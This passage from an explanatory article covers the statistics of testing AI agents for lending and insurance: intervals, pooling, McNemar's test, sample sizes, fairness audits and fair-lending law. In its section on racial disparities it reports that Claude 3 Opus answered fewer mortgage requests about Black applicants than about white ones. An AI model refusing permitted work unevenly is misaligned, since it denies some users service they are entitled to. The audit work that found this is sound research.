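To find where the agent does badly, the company then splits the results by product (mortgages, personal loans, and car, home and health insurance), by correct decision (grant or refuse) and by difficulty (routine or hard). That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 cells of ten files each. A cell with eight correct decisions out of ten has an interval of 49% to 94%, so the company can't tell whether the agent is right almost always or only about half the time on that kind of file.

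Chance will also produce apparent strengths and weaknesses. If the agent's true accuracy is 80% in every cell, we should expect about two cells with perfect scores and two or three with six or fewer correct. There is a 49% chance that at least one cell has five or fewer. A reader might conclude that the agent is excellent at routine car claims and bad at hard mortgage denials, when it is equally good at both.

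Measuring every cell to within 5 points would take 20 × 246 = 4,920 files. The company would need fewer files if it chose one important split in advance. If it compares only routine and hard files, each group has 100 files, and a score of 80% has an interval of 71% to 87%.

### Partial pooling

The company could also let the cells borrow information from one another. Treating each cell separately gives noisy estimates, and using the overall 80% for every cell ignores any real differences. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between:

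estimate for a cell = (correct in the cell + m × overall accuracy) / (cases in the cell + m)

Here m works like a number of borrowed cases. It depends on s, the standard deviation of the true accuracies across cells, and in a simple version of the method

m = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy) / s² − 1

If s is 10 points, m is 0.16 / 0.01 − 1 = 15. A cell with five out of ten then gets an estimate of (5 + 15 × 0.8) / 25 = 68%. A smaller s means more borrowing:

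| Spread of true accuracies, s | Borrowed cases, m | Estimate for 5 of 10 | Estimate for 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 | 76% | 83% |
| 10 points | 15 | 68% | 88% |
| 20 points | 3 | 57% | 95% |

The interval also narrows. With s at 10 points, the cell with five out of ten has a range of 49% to 84%, compared with 24% to 76% from its own ten files alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on deciding when an AI test has enough data, adds that pooled estimates are steadier than either extreme, particularly when some groups have many more observations than others.

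The company has to estimate s from the same 200 files, which is difficult. With ten files per cell, chance alone would give the cell scores a standard deviation of 12.6 points. A true spread of 10 points would raise that only to 15.8, and the two are hard to tell apart with only 20 cells. The range of 49% to 84% is somewhat too narrow because it treats s as known.

Partial pooling also assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results we had no reason to expect the agent to do better in one cell than in another. Our example probably breaks this assumption, because the company labelled half the cells "hard". If the agent's true accuracy on hard mortgage denials is 40%, the pooled estimate with m = 15 will average (4 + 12) / 25 = 64%. Pooling would then hide much of the weakness, even though the company split the results to find such weaknesses.

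A better model pulls each cell's estimate towards the average of similar cells. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by sharing information among the subdivisions of one domain but not between domains. The company could similarly pool hard cells only with other hard cells, but each group would then have fewer cells from which to estimate s.

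Some of the precision gained by pooling comes from its assumptions rather than the data. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this about its own pooled analysis of 20 test items, and adds that its quick approximation understates the uncertainty in small samples. Running the analysis both with and without pooling is a sensible precaution. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) does this for a trial with five laboratory tasks. If a cell looks weak on its own ten files but ordinary after pooling, the company should test more files of that kind before it relies on either estimate.

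## When a small case set can tell two systems apart

A lender uses one agent and is considering a replacement. It runs both on the same 200 loan files. The old agent gets 160 right (80%) and the new one gets 170 right (85%). How strongly those five points favour the new agent depends on how often one agent was right and the other wrong, which the two scores don't reveal. The same scores could arise in very different ways:

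| | Mostly different mistakes | Mostly the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 145 | 160 |
| Only the new agent right | 25 | 10 |
| Only the old agent right | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 30 |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.002 |

A case is discordant when one agent gets it right and the other gets it wrong. The other cases give no reason to prefer either agent. The left column has 40 discordant cases, split 25 to 15, which could easily be luck. The right column has only ten, but the new agent got all of them right.

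McNemar's exact test puts a number on this. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the original version in 1947, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out the exact one. If two systems are equally accurate, each discordant case is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed cases, in either direction. With k discordant cases, of which the smaller number c favour one system,

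p = 2 × [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, c)] / 2^k

with a maximum of 1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is at most 0.05.

Comparing the two agents' confidence intervals would miss the difference between the columns. The Wilson intervals overlap in both columns, at 74% to 85% for the old agent and 79% to 89% for the new one. Arawjo lists checking by eye whether error bars overlap as a common practice that doesn't answer the question. The tester needs the result for each file, so a published table of total scores isn't enough.

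### Why five cases can't be enough

If all b discordant cases favour the same system, c is 0 and the formula reduces to

p = 2^(1 − b)

This is the smallest p-value that b discordant cases can produce. A single case that goes the other way raises it a lot:

| Discordant cases | p if all favour one system | p if one case goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
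| 7 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.021 |

With only five cases in a cell, this test therefore can't give p < 0.05, even if one system gets every case right and the other gets every case wrong. So none of LongHorizon-Bench's five-case comparisons can show a significant difference in accuracy, and neither can a comparison of two agents on a single five-task cell of *SQBench*. When the fixed form decided four of five cases correctly and the running summary decided all five correctly, only one case was discordant, so p = 1.

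Srinivasan also used a stricter significance threshold, dividing 0.05 by four to get 0.0125, because testing four measures makes a significant result by chance more likely. The smallest result that meets this threshold is eight discordant cases that all favour one system (p = 0.008), since seven give p = 0.016. At the middle budget, the summary and keyword retrieval differed on seven files. All seven favoured the summary, a gap of 70 points, but the difference still missed the stricter threshold.

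### When an interval and a test disagree

At the smallest budget, accuracy was ten out of ten with the full log and five out of ten with the running summary, a gap of 0.50. Srinivasan reports a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.20 to 0.80 for this gap, which suggests a real difference because it excludes zero, but the permutation test on the same ten files gave p = 0.066, which isn't significant.

The permutation test assumes that the two designs are interchangeable. It randomly swaps their results within each file and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Swapping changes nothing on the five files that both designs got right. The results on the other five can be arranged in 2^5 = 32 ways, and in only two of those does the same design get all five right, so the exact p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Srinivasan's figure is slightly different, at 0.066, because it comes from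 10,000 random swaps instead of a list of all 32 patterns. The p-value for the compliance gap, also 0.50, was 0.062.

The bootstrap instead resamples the ten observed files, in effect assuming that they include every kind of file that exists. None of them favours the summary, so no resampled set can either, and the gap can never be negative. It is zero only if all ten draws are files where the designs tied, which has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The bootstrap interval would exclude zero even with only four discordant files out of ten, when McNemar's test gives p = 0.125.

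The test is more trustworthy here. In Arawjo's simulations, no bootstrap method for paired right-or-wrong results produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap 95% of the time, even with 100 cases. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap and textbook intervals for paired comparisons were too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval. Arawjo prefers one by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case results and is easy to calculate. It adds one imaginary discordant case in each direction:

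gap = (b − c) / (n + 2)

standard error = √([(b + c + 2) / (n + 2) − gap²] / (n + 2))

Here n is the number of files, b and c are the discordant cases on each side, and the interval is the gap ± 1.96 standard errors. For the full log, with b = 5, c = 0 and n = 10, the interval runs from 5 to 78 points.

So this interval also excludes zero, though only just. Arawjo also recommends a less cautious version of McNemar's test, called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives a p-value of 0.031 when two designs differ on five files and all five favor the same design. But two equally good designs that differ on five files will split five to nil 6.25% of the time, so treating that split as significant carries more than a 5% risk of a false alarm.

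The full log is probably more accurate at that budget, but ten right-or-wrong results are barely enough to show it. The evidence that it preserves facts better is much stronger. The fact-preservation score can differ on every file, and the permutation test gave p = 0.002, about the lowest value possible with ten files.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose the full log is always right at the smallest budget and the summary is right half the time. A new test on ten files would reach significance only if the summary got at least six wrong, so its power would be 38%. With 15 files, the power would be 85%.

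Smaller gaps need far more. If d is the share of files that are discordant, the number of files for 80% power at the 0.05 level is about

n = 7.85 × d / gap²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the left column of the opening example, 20% of files are discordant and the gap is 5 points, so n = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 630. The lender had 200.

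If each agent decided different files instead, the number for each agent would be

n = 7.85 × [θ₁(1 − θ₁) + θ₂(1 − θ₂)] / gap²

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two accuracies. With 80% and 85%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 for each agent. The lender would have to prepare 1,800 files instead of 630.

Pairing helps because some files are hard for everyone, and that shared difficulty cancels out when both agents decide the same files. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one agent would be right on 29% of files, and pairing would not reduce the number of files each agent needs to decide. In practice, mistakes overlap a lot. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the paired calculation reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15.

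The answer is sensitive to both inputs:

| Gap to detect | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 10 points | 80 | 160 | 240 |

A tester rarely knows the discordant share in advance, and a pilot gives only a rough estimate. If ten of 50 pilot files are discordant, the 95% interval for the share is 11% to 33%, so detecting a 5-point gap could take about 350 to 1,040 files. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

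Standard software can also lead users to test too few questions. Kotawala gives an example in which two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 paired questions. A user who takes the unpaired figure from the program G\*Power and adjusts it for the correlation in the obvious way gets 515, because the unpaired figure allows for the variation of only one of the two models.

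A result that just reaches significance doesn't show that the test was large enough. If the true gap is the size that gives p = 0.05, a repeat of the test has only about a 50% chance of being significant. One of Kotawala's comparisons has a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. An approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054. The comparison had about half the questions it needed for 80% power.

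Testers could publish the smallest gap their case set can detect, as *PolyRoute* (2026) does for a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages. The five best fine-tuned systems differ on average on only 3.6% of the benchmark's 322 items. At a strict significance level of 0.01, the smallest detectable gap between them is 3.6 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8, so the benchmark can't rank them.

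### Related cases and the design effect

All these calculations assume independent cases, but files made from one base case aren't independent, and neither are repeated runs of one file. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of related cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The design effect is 1 when the results are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and m when every case in a group gives the same result (ρ = 1). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent cases would be equally informative.

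LOAB, the simulated mortgage lender, tested each model four times on each of three tasks. InsClaimBench has 3,780 claims in 375 case families, or about ten per family.

| Correlation ρ | LOAB: effective number from 12 runs | InsClaimBench: effective number from 3,780 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3,780 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1,980 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 1,010 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 680 |
| 1 | 3 | 375 |

If we assume a correlation ρ of 0.3, InsClaimBench gives about as much information as 1,000 independent claims. The margin of error around an accuracy of 80% is then about 2.5 points instead of 1.3, which is still good. The repeated errors that Toles and colleagues found on MortarBench imply a higher correlation between paired cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 0.69 (0.760 − 0.071), so 0.3 isn't an extreme assumption.

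LOAB can't show which of its two models would do better on other mortgage tasks, however many times each task is run. As the number of runs per task grows, the effective number approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ. With three tasks and a ρ of 0.5, it never exceeds six. A cautious tester would count each task once, according to which model did better on it. Even if one model did better on all three, p would be 2^(1 − 3) = 0.25.

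When two systems are compared, ρ is the correlation between the *differences* in their results, which may be smaller than the correlation between one system's results. If a family is hard for both systems, that difficulty cancels out. But sometimes one system is better at a whole subject, and then grouping can have a large effect. Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between adjacent systems in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four gaps were too small for the test to detect with 80% power, and the number rose to six after allowing for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects.

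A tester with many families can resample whole families instead of estimating ρ. *InsClaimBench* did this when comparing claims written by two models, keeping each base case together with its variants. This is still a bootstrap, but 375 families are enough to avoid the problems a bootstrap has with ten files.

#### What repeated runs do measure

Running each file several times shows how consistent a system is. A system that is right in 80% of runs might always be right on 80% of files and always wrong on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of being right on each file. If the lender runs each file five times, the first kind of system gets all five runs right on 80% of files, and the second does so on only about 33% (0.8^5). With the second kind, an applicant's result depends partly on luck, which the lender can't detect by running each file once.

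*CFAgentBench* (June 2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, ran three models five times on each of 40 tasks. The share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 passed on all five attempts was 29 points lower than its pass rate on single attempts. The researchers trust this drop more than the order of the three models, whose scores were too close to rank with 40 tasks.

A system's results can also vary between runs enough to affect comparisons. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on the same planning and optimisation tasks, and its pass rate on the easy ones had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If a tester ran two systems once each on tasks like these, a 5-point gap could come entirely from this variation. Averaging several runs of each case reduces the variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller (2024) in which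 more responses per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation between cases, so once a system's answers are fairly stable, money is better spent on new cases than on more runs.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Srinivasan describes the full log and the running summary as statistically indistinguishable at the two larger budgets. Both got every decision right, on ten files at the largest budget and five at the middle one, so they never disagreed and p = 1. But even with no disagreements in ten files, the true share of files that the full log gets right and the summary gets wrong could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With five files, it could be as high as 45%. Most pairs of systems would show no significant difference on a test this small.

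To show that two systems are about equally good, a tester has to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The intervals for all 24 comparisons between InsClaimBench's two claim generators include zero, but they also lie entirely within 3 points of zero, which is much better evidence that the choice of generator matters little. All 24 comparisons would pass with a margin of 3 points, but only six, all for property insurance, would pass with a margin of 1 point.

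Often the tester only needs to rule out a difference in one direction. For example, a lender that wants to switch to a cheaper agent needs to know that it isn't much worse than the current one, not whether it's better. A non-inferiority test checks whether any drop in performance is smaller than the margin.

Suppose the lender sets the margin at 5 points and runs both agents on 400 files. The current agent alone is right on 24 files and the cheaper agent alone is right on 20, so the cheaper agent scores one point lower. With b = 20, c = 24 and n = 400, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from −4.3 to +2.3 points. The lower limit is above −5, so the cheaper agent passes.

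With 100 files and similar proportions, the discordant counts might be six and five. McNemar's test gives p = 1, but the interval runs from −7.9 to +5.9 points. The cheaper agent fails because the interval includes losses of more than 5 points. If two agents are equally accurate and 11% of files are discordant, an 80% chance of passing requires about 345 files (7.85 × 0.11 / 0.0025).

With 10,000 files, a loss of one point would be statistically significant but well within the margin, so the lender could still reasonably switch.

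The test result depends on the margin, so the lender should set the margin before the test and base it on costs. If the lender decides 10,000 applications a year, a 5-point margin allows up to 500 more wrong decisions a year. At the earlier average of $1,080 per error, that is $540,000, and the cheaper agent would have to save more than that to justify the margin. The lender may also want a separate, smaller margin for false denials, since applicants bear much of the loss from them.

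Srinivasan's test of the fixed form used a rule of this kind. The form would pass if its average scores were at most 5 points below the summary's. But with five cases, each decision was worth 20 points, so a single extra mistake meant failure. A perfect score would have met the rule without showing that the true difference was under 5 points.

### Many comparisons and rankings

A lender that compares every pair of six agents makes 15 comparisons, since K systems form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes testing every pair as the natural approach but notes that it creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If the agents are all equally good and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 15 independent comparisons would have a 54% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^15). The lender's comparisons aren't independent,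 because they share agents and files, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, as Srinivasan did for the four measures. With 15 comparisons the threshold is 0.0033, and meeting it takes ten discordant cases that all favour one system. LongHorizon-Bench's main stage compared five designs, which form ten pairs, on four measures, making 40 comparisons at each budget. Correcting for all 40 would lower the threshold to 0.00125. Meeting that would take 11 discordant cases that all favour one system, but the benchmark contains only ten cases.

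Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false positive equally well. It orders the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Comparing the full log with the summary at the smallest budget gives p-values of 0.002 for facts, 0.003 for reasoning, 0.062 for compliance and 0.066 for decisions. Their thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the differences in facts and reasoning are significant and the other two aren't.

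Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the comparisons share the same cases. For 30 cases or more, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for that overlap. But a lender with a small case set is better off making fewer comparisons. It could choose one main comparison and one main measure before the test, and treat any other findings as ideas for later tests.

Ranking models involves many comparisons, even if nobody reports a p-value. Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, in *evalci*. After correcting for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models three times on 41 business tasks in October 2026. It couldn't separate the best four, which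 committed violations in 22% to 24% of their runs. Placing such models in a shared tier is more accurate than numbering them one to four.

The top score in a comparison also tends to overstate that system's accuracy. Suppose six agents all have a true accuracy of 80% and make unrelated mistakes. On 100 files, the highest score will average about 85% and the lowest about 75%. A lender that picks the top scorer and expects 85% accuracy will still get only about 80%. It should run the chosen agent on new files and use that score instead.

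## Whether overall agreement hides unequal treatment

An accuracy score averages over all applicants, so it can't show who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose a system decides 100 loan files from each of two groups, such as men and women. Under the policy, 70 files in each group should be approved and 30 denied.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 68 | 62 |
| False denials | 2 | 8 |
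| False approvals | 8 | 2 |
| Correct denials | 22 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of qualified applicants denied | 2.9% | 11.4% |

The system makes ten mistakes in each group. Most of those in Group 1 are false approvals, while most in Group 2 are false denials, so a qualified applicant from Group 2 is four times as likely to be turned down as one from Group 1. Cohen's kappa doesn't reveal this difference either, since it is slightly higher for Group 2 (0.77 against 0.75). A tester has to report false denials and false approvals separately for each group.

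### How many applicants a comparison needs

Even a fourfold difference can be due to chance in a sample this small. If both groups had the same false denial rate, ten false denials would split eight to two or more unevenly about 10% of the time.

To detect a gap between groups of different people, the tester can use the formula for unpaired comparisons from the previous section. With denial rates of 20% and 25%, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of applicants in each group is

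n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² = 1,090

or about 2,180 in total. The number depends on the rates. A gap between 5% and 10% takes about 430 in each group, and one between 45% and 50% takes about 1,560. If the tester is comparing false denials, only qualified applicants count. Where 70% of applicants qualify, finding 430 of them means collecting about 620 files per group.

A gap between groups' overall denial rates doesn't show that the lender treated anyone unequally, because the groups may differ in income, debt or credit history. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined confidential records of US mortgage applications. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and automated underwriting systems that aren't given applicants' race approved them less often. Risk factors visible in the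 records explained most of the gap in lenders' denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and other risk factors explained at least part of the rest.

### Changing one fact in a matched file

A matched-file test removes those differences by using the same file twice. The tester changes only a name, a stated race or a neighbourhood, and checks whether the decision changes. The two versions of the $20,000 loan file would have the same income, credit score and debts.

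Running each file twice under different names takes far fewer files, because only pairs with different decisions count. Suppose changing the name turns a favourable outcome into a denial in 6% of all files and a denial into a favourable outcome in 1%. The gap is again 5 points, but only 7% of the pairs have different decisions, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.05² ≈ 220 files, each run twice.

It also needs no reference decision, because if the policy doesn't allow race to matter and the two versions get different decisions, at least one of those decisions must be wrong.

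A test that changes only the name on a file misses the effect of proxies, which are lawful factors that stand in for group membership. Suppose 30% of the applicants in one group and 10% in another depend on freelance income less than a year old. A lender that requires 12 months of freelance income will exclude a much larger share of the first group. Changing the name doesn't change the income, so both versions of the file are denied and the test finds no gap.

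The changed fact can also suggest more than one thing. A name may suggest social class as well as race, and a neighbourhood may suggest property values. A matched-file test shows that the system responded to the change, but it doesn't always show which of these meanings caused the response.

### Race, names and cities on mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind on language models. The researchers took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two stated races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended a decision and an interest rate for each of the 6,000 versions.

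The AI model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. At least 8.5% of the matched pairs must therefore have received different decisions. Under any policy that ignores race, one decision in each of those pairs was wrong, so at least 4.25% of all the decisions were wrong. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average loan, the extra interest would come to about $35,700 over 30 years.

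The model's overall agreement with lenders gave little sign of unequal treatment. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, a superseded version of the paper from July 2024, reported that the model's approval decisions matched those of real lenders for 92.3% of applications. But the lenders had approved 92% of the sample, so a program that approved every application would have matched them about as often.

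All eight models tested recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Five also approved them less often, and one of the other three approved everybody. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all the requests about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. A tester who scores only the answered cases would miss this difference.

Stating an applicant's race is unrealistic, so Bowen and colleagues also tried subtler signals. Names that most people perceive as Black lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest share of Black residents in a state to the one with the largest raised interest rates by 0.06 points but did not significantly affect approvals. These effects are much smaller than those of stating race directly, and the researchers acknowledge that names and cities could be linked to lending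 outcomes for reasons other than race.

Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

The researchers argue that the higher rates weren't a sensible response to risk, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 loans had similar rates of late payment. That evidence is thin. In slides from January 2026, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) put the difference at 1.1 points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could be from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher for Black borrowers. The matched-file results don't depend on this comparison, but they come from models available in April 2024, all of which have long since been replaced by newer ones.

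### When the gap is in the reasons

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, a November 2026 audit, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested neighbourhoods instead of stated race, and looked at the reasons for each denial as well as the decision. They took 2023 applications that lenders had denied in areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and paired each with a version set in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. The two versions differed only in the area's minority share of the population and its relative income, which varied by at most 10 percentage points. This gave 8,373 pairs from five states.

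Four small open models decided each pair under four prompts. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the version from the minority area, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair and obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
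| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models, and some made the gap wider. "Use no bias" did succeed in the earlier experiment, but that experiment used a larger model and stated race explicitly. The four models also received their instructions in a chat format that at least three of them weren't trained on, which may have weakened the effect. A lender can't assume that a fairness instruction works without testing it on its own system.

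The widest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white areas. Lenders had denied all of these applications, so each denial by the model counts as agreement. A tester who scored agreement would therefore conclude that the model was more accurate for Hispanic areas.

Mistral-7B's reasons for denying applications look unequal, even though the model looks fair in the table. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the white-area version. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like "Other", and Agarwal and colleagues note that it is borderline under Regulation B, which requires specific reasons.

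Some of the reasons had no basis in the file. The prompts contained no credit information, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason for 52.6% of its denials in the Black-area versions of the Georgia prompts and 45.9% in the white-area versions. Both rates are a problem, because a denial letter giving that reason would be unsupported for any applicant.

The researchers also compared the models' reasons with the lenders', using Jaccard similarity:

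Jaccard similarity = reasons that both gave / all the different reasons that either gave

If the lender cites only the debt ratio and the model cites the debt ratio, collateral and credit history, the similarity is 1/3. Average similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, where 1 would mean identical lists. These scores are poor, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Lenders had seen credit scores, savings and job histories that the prompts left out. Qwen2.5-7B also gave 4.5 to 6 reasons on average, and a list of five can't score above 0.2 against a lender's single reason.

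The missing information may have inflated the decision gaps too, because a model with little other information may give more weight to the neighbourhood. Larger models with full files might do better, and these results don't measure current commercial systems. The audit's more lasting contribution is its method, which any lender could apply to its own letters.

### Names on deposits

The name test in MortarBench used newer models on a narrower question. Toles and colleagues inserted a deposit labelled with a person's name into a bank statement and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". They used ten names per language.

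Across seven models, English names got a foreign label 15.7% of the time and non-English names 74.0%. The rate was 92.4% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts. Those scripts would be unusual in a US bank record, so they might reasonably count as evidence for the label. The same names in Latin letters, which are a better test, still got the label 52.9% of the time. Spanish and French names got it 46.4% of the time.

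Models differed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names written in Latin letters as foreign, while GPT-5.5 labelled none of them as foreign. But each language had only ten names, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% for that language, by the exact binomial method.

The confidence threshold described earlier reduced the average gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. The question encouraged guessing because it asked what "could" be foreign. Mislabeling local money as foreign isn't a denial, but it may lead to requests for more documents and a slower decision.

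### Why the four-fifths ratio is unstable

The four-fifths ratio, which comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978, is a common tool for screening group outcomes. The tester divides the lower group approval rate by the higher one and investigates if the result is below 0.8.

With 20 applicants in each group, one decision can change the result. If the lender approves 16 applicants from Group 1 and 13 from Group 2, the ratio of approval rates is 0.65 / 0.80 = 0.81, which passes. If it approves only 12 from Group 2, the ratio is 0.75, which fails. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for Group 2 to a modest advantage.

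Under a binomial model, if the true approval rate is 80% in both groups, there is a 16% chance that one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's. If the true rate is 50% in both, that chance is 46%. The ratio can also miss real gaps. If the true rates are 80% for Group 1 and 60% for Group 2, the true ratio is 0.75, but the observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher in 40% of samples of this size.

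Testing more applicants solves this problem. With 200 per group, a false alarm is very unlikely at an 80% approval rate. Two other problems remain. Approval rates of 95% and 90% give a ratio of 0.95, which passes easily, even though one group is denied twice as often as the other. The ratio also leaves out who qualified. In the table at the start of this section, the system approves 76 applicants from Group 1 and 64 from Group 2, a ratio of 0.84, so it passes despite the fourfold difference in false denials.

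### What US law requires in late 2026

Treating an applicant worse because of race is still unlawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so matched-file tests remain directly relevant. But in its April 2026 rule, the CFPB takes the position that the act doesn't allow disparate impact claims, reversing its earlier reading. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

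Courts may disagree with the agency. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair housing groups and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first challenge to the rule in Washington, DC, in May. Rouzer describes a second challenge, which began in Massachusetts on October 29. Neither case appears to have led to a decision on the rule by early December.

The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims, as the housing coalition NLIHC notes. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed removing its own test for these claims and leaving the matter to the courts. It did not call the claims invalid, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). A mortgage lender can therefore still face these claims under federal law, but the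 Act generally does not cover the $20,000 personal loan. State law may allow disparate impact claims over that loan. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact.

Among the states, Colorado has gone furthest towards requiring insurers to test numerically for unequal treatment. A 2021 law, separate from the one that takes effect in January 2027, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and to investigate any statistically significant approval gap of at least 5 percentage points. An insurer with only a few hundred applicants from a group would often have failed to detect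 a 5-point gap. The regulator had not adopted the draft by mid-2025, and its present status is unclear.

### Do group outcomes belong in a test of correctness?

Opponents argue that correctness should be judged one decision at a time. On this view, if a system applies a lawful policy perfectly to every file, no decision is wrong, even if results differ between groups. Bhutta and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since groups with different credit risks will have different denial rates under the same rules. The 2025 executive order behind the federal changes says that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that the old approach often relied on disparities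 without showing what caused them.

Supporters reply that the policy may be the problem. Rouzer describes disparate impact law as aimed at practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Testing decisions against the policy can't detect such practices. Existing gaps also aren't always a fixed result of risk. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) studied legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and found that lenders significantly reduced their denial rates for Black applicants after settling discrimination claims, offsetting their earlier gaps relative to competitors. This shows that lenders could change the outcome, but not whether the additional loans were good ones.

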